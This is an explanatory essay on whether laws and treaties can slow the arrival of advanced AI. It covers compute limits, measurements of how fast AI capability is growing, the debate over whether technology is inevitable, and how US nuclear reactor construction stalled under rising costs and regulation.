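# Can policy slow advanced AI and keep it under human control?

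## What slowing AI means, and what governments can act on

Slowing AI means using laws, treaties or agreements between companies to make the most capable AI systems arrive later than they otherwise would. The usual target is advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Superintelligence would go further and be far more capable than any person at nearly all such work. The question of pace is already relevant because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

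People disagree about whether governments can do much to slow or prevent advanced AI. Some argue that policy can postpone it, perhaps by a decade or two, but cannot prevent it. Others point to technologies that societies have held back for longer, and argue that the time gained could determine whether people stay in control of AI.

Human control is people's ability to decide what AI systems do and to reverse those decisions. For a single system, this means someone can give it instructions, check its work, and switch it off. For example, OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

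A society can lose control of its course even if every AI system follows instructions. Suppose every company hands its purchasing, hiring and research to such systems. A company that took those decisions back would fall behind its rivals, so none does, and after some years nobody can change direction. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #197*, opposes what he calls "handover", even to a superintelligence that is aligned, meaning one that pursues what its developers and users intend. He also thinks very strong forces would push towards it. Extra years of alignment research would help people control an AI system but would do little to help society control its course, which depends on institutions.

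### Four things a policy can do

A policy can delay a technology once, lower its rate of progress, stop it at a certain level, or limit its use while research continues. People call all of these "slowing down", but they have very different results.

Suppose the best model today can finish tasks that take a skilled person one week, and the length of task it can finish doubles every four months. With three doublings a year, the best model could finish eight-week tasks after one year, 64-week tasks after two, and 512-week tasks (about ten years of one person's work) after three.

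| Policy | 8-week tasks | 64-week tasks | 512-week tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 1 | year 2 | year 3 |
| One-year halt, then the old pace | year 2 | year 3 | year 4 |
| Half the pace for good | year 2 | year 4 | year 6 |
| Stop at 8-week tasks | year 1 | not while the rule holds | not while the rule holds |
| Limits on use only | year 1, in the laboratory | year 2, in the laboratory | year 3, in the laboratory |

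With either a one-year halt or a permanent half pace, AI reaches eight-week tasks one year later. The halt also delays every later milestone by one year, while the half pace delays 64-week tasks by two years and 512-week tasks by three. The delay keeps growing until progress returns to its normal pace. If progress runs at a fraction *r* of its normal pace for *T* years and then recovers, the total delay is (1 − *r*) × *T* years, so two years at half pace cause the same delay as one year of standstill. A ten-year delay would take ten years of standstill, or twenty at half pace.

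Katja Grace (2022) uses slightly different categories in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She includes slower AI progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. The shift of effort does not fit neatly into the table because it slows one branch of research and may well speed up another.

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, contrasts checkpoints with a speed limit. At a checkpoint, a company whose model has reached a certain level of capability must stop making it more powerful until the company can show that it can keep the model under control. A speed limit applies from the start, whether or not anyone has found a danger.

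Limits on use differ from the other kinds of limits and are easily mistaken for limits on development. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models and everyone could go on using ChatGPT as before. Similarly, a ban on selling a model does not stop its developer from training the next one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. A rule that took effect only at release would not have slowed the development of any of them.

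### Compute and effective compute

Rodriguez thinks the most obvious way to set a speed limit is to limit computing power. Compute is the calculation used to train or run a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the huge set of numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on its training data. Running it means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task.

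Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measure an amount of computation, much as kilometres measure distance driven, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. An inspector who knew the hardware could calculate the total by hand. For example, if 100,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and are busy 40% of the time for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

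A fixed limit on compute restricts AI less each year because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Rodriguez compares a compute limit to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones and was reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power.

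Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, measured relative to some starting date. If methods become twice as efficient, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP does what 2 × 10²⁶ did before. A legal ceiling on FLOP therefore slows the growth of capability without stopping it, because effective compute still grows as fast as methods improve, even when physical compute is fixed.

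Something similar happens with a pause, which is a temporary halt to a defined kind of development. If a government halts large training runs for a year while factories keep shipping chips and researchers keep refining methods, the first run after the halt starts with more effective compute than the last one before it. The net delay is then less than a year, possibly much less.

### What a government can see and restrict

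The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* lists four inputs to AI research: coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own), data, human labour and compute. Money and methods belong on the list too. The six inputs differ greatly in how visible they are to outsiders.

Chips are the easiest input to see because they are physical goods, and a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, needs an enormous number of specialised ones running together in giant data centres with large electricity connections. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so their supply is a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input through which governments can control a technology. Grace lists regulation of chip production and trade among the ways to reduce the compute available for AI. Electricity is even easier to meter and ration, but a general restriction on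 supply would also harm other users, such as hospitals and steelworks.

Governments can also see much of the money in AI, because companies report to investors and tax offices. They could tax it or restrict investment, but these measures would be imprecise because the same funds pay for running current models and training new ones.

People and methods are harder to control. A state can refuse a visa or forbid its citizens to work for a foreign laboratory, but it cannot easily stop a researcher from having an idea, and once one laboratory has the idea, others can easily copy it. The main tool is restricting publication. Grace suggests that journals could check a result and announce that it exists without giving the details. She cites the physicist Leó Szilárd and his colleagues, who used a similar arrangement in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Scientists have to agree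 to such an arrangement, which is a lot to ask, and the secrecy also hides their work from regulators.

The newest input is the labour of AI systems. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the best agents for three months and, separately, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. Answers to hypothetical questions may overstate what researchers would actually give up, but these suggest that agents already substitute for a fair amount of the other inputs.

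AI agents need chips to run, so a limit on the total number of chips would restrain the work they do, but a cap on the compute for any one training run would not, because it doesn't cover the compute used to run them. Nobody outside a company can see how much research its agents do unless the company reports it. This is one reason OpenAI wants a legal duty to report signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

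How much this matters depends on what is driving progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If so, most of the speed-up comes from something governments can see less well than compute.

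That conclusion is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, limiting money and hardware is still a good way for governments to slow AI.

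A government could also regulate results instead of inputs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity would reflect better methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi likes the idea but notes that perplexity covers only the initial training on text, not anything developers do to a model afterwards. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite almost three years of major progress between them, so a law based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

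### How fast AI is moving, and what a year's delay means

The best-known measure of pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time of their successful attempts. METR then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually takes much less time than this to do the work.

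*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but METR's range for it ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little to test it on.

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about one working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from the news site The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

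The doubling time depends on the starting date. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The November figure of about 110 days is within that range, so it isn't evidence of further acceleration. The doubling time does seem more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, adjusted METR's analysis for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

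Another measure gives a similar pace. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. On Epoch's figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes. By Naam's rule of thumb, about five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, measured by the stricter standard of 80% success. The time horizon would then double every 4.3 months on Epoch's figure and every 3.7 months on OpenAI's.

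All of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's November study also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam goes further, calculating that on real research work, AI systems reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

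He is probably right about the level, but the pace is less clear. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is a few hours, far short of a working week. They also completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas in March they had completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The task length at which they succeed 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had begun to give them easier work.

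A one-year halt holds back more capability when AI is improving faster. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows about tenfold in a year (2 to the power 12/3.6). A one-year halt that began now, with no catching up afterwards, would leave the best models at week-long tasks in late 2027, when they would otherwise have reached tasks of about ten weeks. The difference would be a factor of just under four on the slower trend since 2019, and about 17 on METR's January estimate for the period since 2024.

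Faster AI progress leaves less time to make rules. For AI to go from week-long tasks to year-long ones, the length of the tasks it can do must double between five and six times, which would take about 20 months at the November rate. If AI labour made progress twice as fast, it would take about ten months.

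## The argument that policy can delay advanced AI but not prevent it

Many people think that laws and treaties can do no more than postpone advanced AI. Their case, the delay-only argument, has four steps:

1. Once the knowledge and tools for a technology exist, someone invents it soon afterwards.
2. A useful technology has many potential inventors, so stopping some of them leaves others to do the work.
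3. If a technology gives its users a large, quick advantage that nothing else offers, some company or state will adopt it, and rivals will have to follow.
4. Advanced AI is a technology of this kind.

A ban would then delay advanced AI but not prevent it. This conclusion also assumes that no ban can cover every capable group for as long as the technology remains possible. People who make the argument rarely state this assumption, though much of the dispute is about it.

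The argument is older than today's AI. According to a review in American Scientist, the technology writer Kevin Kelly supported a general version of it by observing that several people often invent the same device at nearly the same time, and that ancient societies far apart developed similar techniques. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the fullest recent statement of the argument, applies the same two observations to AI. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley and argues that barriers, such as bans on some technologies, "will only delay the inevitable". It is about the automation of all jobs, including physical ones, which goes further than advanced AI, but the reasoning is the same for both.

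All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable". Luke Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that nobody needs to recruit for something that will happen anyway. Drago has a commercial interest too, as co-founder of a company that builds AI to serve individual users rather than replace them. His objection isn't quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues accept that people can change the date, and new engineers might bring it forward. But if a small company can bring the date forward by hiring, a government can presumably push it back by much more.

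### What simultaneous invention shows

The best evidence for the first two steps is how often inventors have independently invented the same thing. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

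The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such cases were the rule, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the physicist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton also thought most single discoveries would have had a second discoverer if the first had not published. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, Merton's evidence was how much scientists worry about being first, which makes sense only if others are close behind. This claim is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any single discovery can count as one that would have had a second discoverer.

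Larger collections of cases give some support. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, three, and so on. Kelly takes the result to mean that inventors are more or less interchangeable.

The usual model here is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate. If possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each over some period, the model implies that 37% will have no discoverer, 37% will have one, and 26% will have two or more. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested the idea on more than 40 million journal articles. It counted papers as the same discovery if each independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper in place of the old one. Breakthroughs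 did tend to have several discoverers, as Merton expected, but a few had many more than his Poisson model predicts.

For the same average, such an uneven spread also implies more discoveries that nobody makes in a given period. Many people are trying to build advanced AI, so it is probably at the crowded end, and to that extent the study supports the delay-only argument. But neither study could include inventions that nobody ever made. Drago makes a similar point about Roman concrete, which later builders could not reproduce for centuries. He writes that if the Romans had never invented it, no one would know that anything was missing.

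The more serious difficulty lies in Merton's own theory. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when both the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem, because of social needs or developments within the science. Governments influence what investigators work on all the time, through research grants, patents and prohibitions. Barnett and colleagues call the economic incentives behind technology "unavoidable", which assumes the point in dispute.

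Suppose 20 teams are working on a problem, each would need 20 years on average to solve it alone, and luck determines which team solves it first. The expected wait is one year. If one team gives up, the wait grows by less than three weeks. If a law leaves only two teams at work, the expected wait is ten years, and if it leaves none, the invention doesn't arrive. Simultaneous discovery is evidence that individual inventors are replaceable while many others have the same reasons to work on the problem, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a government changes those reasons for everyone.

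The number of teams that could build advanced AI therefore matters. *On Inevitability* (2026) counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and notes that they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to make a little progress. That count is too low because it omits Google, and DeepSeek's cheap model of early 2025 showed that followers can catch up for much less money. Still, the group is small compared with most industries. Another essay, *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, adds that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that such a cluster is hard to rebuild elsewhere if regulation destroys it. Stopping the leaders could therefore delay advanced AI for longer than the number of potential successors suggests.

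Barnett and colleagues offer one example from AI itself. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The two-year gap suggests that developers use new compute quickly when nothing stops them, but it doesn't show how long they would have taken under a ban. Drago also disputes that AI arrived on a fixed schedule. Google published the paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, though keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, but if he is even partly right, different choices could have delayed it.

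### What separate civilisations had in common

The second observation is that societies with no contact have developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farming, cities laid out in grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so every society finds it in the end.

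Drago replies with the example of the wheel, which they list among the things that civilisations invented independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than 60 miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals. Drago disagrees because people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals.

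Whatever the reason, a society knew of a very useful technology for centuries and left it almost unused. A defender of the delay-only argument can fairly answer that the Spanish did bring wheeled transport to Mexico, which fits the idea that a delay ends when a rival arrives. The example also shows how much timing matters. In 1519 Spain had ocean-going ships and steel weapons and the Aztecs did not, which gave Spain an advantage even if the Aztecs might eventually have had them too.

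### The test of technologies without substitutes

The third step claims that someone will adopt a sufficiently useful technology, yet people have held some technologies back. Barnett and colleagues think a technology is easy to restrict when something else does the job about as well and almost as cheaply, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. They therefore count only irreplaceable technologies as real tests of whether people can control what they build. Nuclear weapons are the main such case, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop them. Barnett and colleagues also cite Britain's failed ban on exporting industrial machinery and America's failed limits on encryption. Their one real exception is human cloning, which they set aside because any competitive advantage from it would take decades to appear.

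Drago objects that the claim narrows over the course of the essay. Early on, technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once conditions are right, but later this holds only for those that offer a decisive advantage. Drago also objects that nothing could refute the claim, because if a society gives up a technology, a determinist can always say that the technology can't have been decisive.

The second complaint is too strong, because anyone can estimate how quickly a technology would pay off, and whether it has substitutes, before knowing whether governments managed to restrict it. For example, a human clone would take about 20 years to grow up whether or not cloning is legal. The test does have content, but it leaves very few cases to learn from, and Barnett and colleagues chose theirs knowing how each had turned out. A fairer version would list technologies by the size and speed of their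 advantage before looking up their histories.

Their best case also needs a closer look, because "inevitable" can mean either that somebody will eventually build an invention or that it will become common. Kelly makes this distinction on his blog, The Technium, and thinks nearly every possible invention is inevitable in the first sense but few are in the second. Nuclear weapons appeared quickly but didn't spread to every state that wanted them. *On Inevitability* mentions Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland, which were all once interested but don't have the bomb.

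What policy has to prevent depends on the danger. If a single uncontrollable superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe, a ban has to stop the first one from being built. If the danger is that companies and governments gradually hand over their decisions to AI, policy has to limit widespread use, which laws have a better record of doing than stopping the first instance of a technology.

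Governments can also create substitutes. Drago points out that fossil fuels had no good alternative until governments subsidised renewable energy for long enough to make it competitive. He would like them to do the same for AI that helps people work, and for narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If such tools delivered most of the medical and scientific benefits, there would be less to gain from breaking a ban on more general systems.

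Barnett and colleagues think that such tools will lose to full automation in the long run. A vacuum helps a person clean a room faster, for example, but the person still has to be there, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This argument is convincing for work where the human is the bottleneck. Drago himself doubts that tools for workers will stay cheaper at every task forever, so his proposal is more likely to weaken the pressure to build advanced AI than to remove it.

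The fourth step is that advanced AI gives its owner a large advantage, but this is true only if the owner keeps control of it. *On Inevitability* argues that superintelligence would make the economy grow explosively and that people would get none of the benefit, because they would no longer be in charge. If so, the United States and China would both be better off without it and would have good reason to agree not to build it. But governments may disagree about the risk, and one that thinks the risk is low will still want the advantage. A shared belief in the danger would make a ban much easier, but a ban that relied only on that belief would fail as soon as one capable state changed its mind.

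### "Eventually" sets no date

The most careful long-run version of the argument is the technological completion conjecture, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". Short-term choices affect when a capability arrives, but general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes even a neglected technology so easy to develop that "a tiny effort" is enough.

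In the example of the 20 teams, the two remaining teams would therefore come to need less than 20 years each. Better chips, mathematics and understanding of the brain would keep making the problem easier, even if all of that work took place outside AI, so a ban on AI research alone would tend to become less effective over time. This is the best reason to expect delay rather than prevention, and simultaneous invention adds little to it.

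But the conjecture is a weaker argument about policy than it looks. Bostrom describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that is within their reach, even while science continues. A successful permanent ban would have this second result. He also says that people might obtain a capability and never use it, and he suggests that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or not at all.

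The delay-only argument doesn't depend on strong technological determinism, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines as the view that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. The paper criticises this view for neglecting institutions and the people who act through them, but someone can agree and still think that the effects of a ban wear off.

The conjecture also gives no date, which matters more than its possible exceptions. *On Inevitability* proposes replacing "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. People can check the claim that "superintelligence is 10-inevitable", whereas "superintelligence is inevitable" covers the whole future, in which almost anything might happen. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, makes the same point using the image of the stream. It says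 that water does tend to run downhill, but some ice on Earth has stayed frozen for over a million years.

The distinction between delaying and preventing matters less once the claim specifies a length of time. Every ban that has worked so far counts as a delay, because none has had time to prove permanent. Even a ban that held for 200 years would be a delay, though it would look like prevention to everyone alive when it began. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher, 2025) makes a similar point about the wider debate over whether AI will transform society. Fisher thinks the two camps disagree less about the technology than about how far ahead to look and what path they expect technology to take.

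### Where a figure of ten or twenty years would come from

People who make the delay-only argument often put the delay at a decade or two. Barnett and colleagues give no figure, and none follows from their premises. The closest figure in recent proposals is a target reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen want governments to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. They are proposing how long society should take, not estimating the longest delay that policy could achieve.

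An estimate of the delay depends on at least three quantities: how far the restriction keeps AI below the level it is meant to prevent, how fast better methods close that gap, and how long governments enforce the rule. Suppose a treaty limits compute, and advanced AI would need 1,000 times the permitted amount with today's methods. If methods become twice as efficient every year, the permitted amount will be enough after ten doublings, or about ten years. If the treaty also slows research so that each doubling takes two years, it will be enough after about 20 years. If advanced AI would have arrived in three years without the treaty, the treaty delays it by about seven years in the first case and 17 in the second.

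A delay of a decade or two is therefore a reasonable guess on these assumptions, but it depends on all of them. If the gap were 30-fold instead of 1,000-fold, about five doublings would be enough, and the delay in the first case would be only two years. If governments kept lowering the limit as methods improved, the delay could last as long as they could enforce the lower limit. If one major state left the treaty after four years, the improvement in methods would hardly matter.

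The other possible basis is history. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kelly plots how long past bans on technologies lasted against the year they began, and finds that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up. But his chart includes only bans that have ended, which produces some of this pattern by itself. A ban from 1600 could appear on it after lasting 300 years, while one from 1980 could appear only if it was short. The recent bans on the chart would look brief even if bans lasted as long as ever.

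### What a delay changes

Legislators can easily move from believing that policy cannot prevent advanced AI to believing that policy should not try to slow it, and there is some evidence that they do. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, where industry witnesses often described AI as unstoppable. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal came to treat attempts to pause or curb AI as unfeasible. Yet the delay-only argument accepts that a pause would work for a while. If enough legislators reason as Blumenthal did, there will be no delay at all, and the argument will seem to have been right because legislators did not act, not because of anything about the technology.

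Delaying a technology can also change its results. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that the countries that left the British Empire would all have become independent sooner or later, because Britain was too small to run such an empire forever. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India the change displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, the company or country that leads in AI this year may not be the one that leads in ten years, and ten more years of work could change how safely anyone can build it. Drago adds that the order of inventions is partly open, since nothing forces people to develop tools for cyberattacks before the defences against them. Bostrom also allows that, even if people eventually obtain every important capability, the results may depend on the order in which the technologies arrive and on the laws and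 institutions in place when they do.

None of this makes delay good in itself. The lead might pass to someone worse, and medical advances would come later. *Water Above the Ocean* acknowledges that slower progress would mean more deaths, including those of children. Barnett and colleagues think these losses are decisive, and that machines should do all the work as soon as possible because of the cures and wealth that would follow. They give this argument only a few sentences, but it is the part of their essay that counts against delay, since the fact that something will happen eventually is no reason to hurry it.

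## Nuclear power in the United States: how an industry stopped building

American electricity companies ordered 42 nuclear reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and none between 1979 and 2003, although no federal law banned them. Barnett and colleagues set this case aside because coal and gas could do much the same job. It still matters to the dispute because safety rules helped stop a large industry from building a working technology, and the halt lasted more than 30 years. Researchers disagree about how much of the halt the rules caused.

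### Orders, starts and completions

Popular accounts often say that the United States built no nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023. In fact orders, construction starts and completions stopped at different times, because a reactor takes years to get from one stage to the next. The EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, from the federal agency for energy statistics, counts the stages separately:

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power operating licences |
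|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–65 | 29 | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 1966–74 | 217 | 16 | 108 | 50 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 17 |
| 1979–96 | 0 | 71 | 2 | 51 |

Orders for new reactors stopped first, with the last two placed in 1978. Companies eventually cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered. By 1983 they had spent about $10 billion on projects they later scrapped, according to POWER Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*.

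Reactor construction starts stopped after 1977 or 1978, depending on the source, and resumed about 35 years later, in 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Companies tried to resume building sooner. The EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011* lists 18 applications for new licences between 2007 and 2009, but regulators had approved none of them by the end of 2011.

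Utilities kept completing reactors long after they stopped ordering them. Regulators licensed 51 reactors to run at full power between 1980 and 1996, all from the earlier boom. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, which had stood unfinished for decades, followed in 2016. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, were the first reactors begun after the 1970s to be completed.

Meanwhile, annual output from nuclear plants rose from 276 billion kilowatt-hours in 1978 to 764 billion in 2003, and their share of the country's electricity from 12.5% to about 20%, because new plants opened and existing ones ran for more of the year. Anyone who judged the industry by its output would not have noticed for a generation that building had halted.

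### How rules raised costs without a ban

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to take over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also promoted nuclear power. The NRC opened in January 1975, after the slump in orders had begun. By the end of September 1974, companies had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

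The rules had also begun to multiply before the NRC existed. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. In 1971 a court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced regulators to revise their requirements, which affected 88 reactors in permitting, construction or licensing.

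New rules cost the most when they applied to plants already half built. Engineers had to change the design, and workers sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it while other crews waited. These delays gave regulators more time to issue further rules before the plant was finished.

Delay also added interest, because owners borrowed to build and could not sell electricity until the plant was finished. Suppose a plant needs $1 billion of labour and materials, which its owner borrows in equal instalments at the end of each year at 10% interest. If construction takes five years, the owner owes about $1.22 billion on completion. If it takes 12 years, the debt is about $1.78 billion. If new requirements also double the labour and materials, the debt reaches about $3.6 billion, almost three times the original figure. At 5% interest, that last figure would be about $2.7 billion, so slow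 construction adds much more to the debt when interest rates are high.

Nuclear plants are especially sensitive to this because construction accounts for at least 60% of the cost of their electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power*. A gas plant costs less to build but more to fuel, and its owner buys the fuel only once the plant is running.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979, made the problem worse. Excluding interest, reactors under construction at the time typically cost 2.8 times as much as those completed earlier, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. The accident didn't cause all of this difference, because costs were already rising quickly. The Cato Institute puts the increase at 190% among the 48 reactors begun after 1966 and finished before the accident.

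*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 categories and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. Pielke lists this figure among the effects of changing regulation, but it only shows what the money was spent on, and bad management also raises the cost of supervision.

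The study comes closer to separating the causes for one part of the plant, the airtight containment building around the reactor. It attributes about 30% of the rise in that building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspections and checks that interrupted work on site. Another 30% came from research and design changes, some of which also had safety aims, and most of the rest came from productivity losses with other causes. These estimates depend on the researchers' judgement about how to assign changes to causes, and the containment building makes up only 3–4% of a plant's cost. Still, they suggest that regulation was a large cause of the increase but probably not the only one.

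### Costs in the United States, France and South Korea

Most comparisons between countries use overnight cost, which is the cost of building a plant, excluding interest during construction. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives this figure for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. In 2010 dollars, American costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some plants completed after Three Mile Island. Construction times rose from 40–60 months to 150–200 months.

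France built its first large series of reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and costs rose only modestly within the series. South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, and a pair begun in 1997 cost $1,690. The most recent Korean reactors in the data cost between $1,762 and $2,061. In each country, a single state-owned company built the same design repeatedly, whereas American companies bought dozens of designs from four competing manufacturers.

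*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) used the same data to calculate learning rates, the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. The American rate was 23% until the world had about 32 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. After that it was −94%, so American costs nearly doubled with each further doubling of world capacity. South Korea's rate was 33%.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, object that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of why slow projects are expensive. They also point out that the Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility and that nobody has audited them independently. Both objections are fair, and the second makes Korea, the best example of falling costs, also the least certain one.

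The French figures are also in dispute. Grubler's earlier study, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, estimated that costs increased about 3.5 times. The increase was only about 1.5 times in accounts that the French state auditor published in 2012, but Koomey and colleagues say these left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs. Even on the higher estimate, France did much better than the United States, but its costs still rose despite standard designs and stable regulation.

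### Why the orders stopped

The timing suggests that rules did not start the collapse in reactor orders. Companies ordered 21 reactors in 1971, 38 in 1972 and 42 in 1973, while the number of rules was already growing. Orders then fell by 90% in two years, during an oil crisis, high inflation and a shortage of capital.

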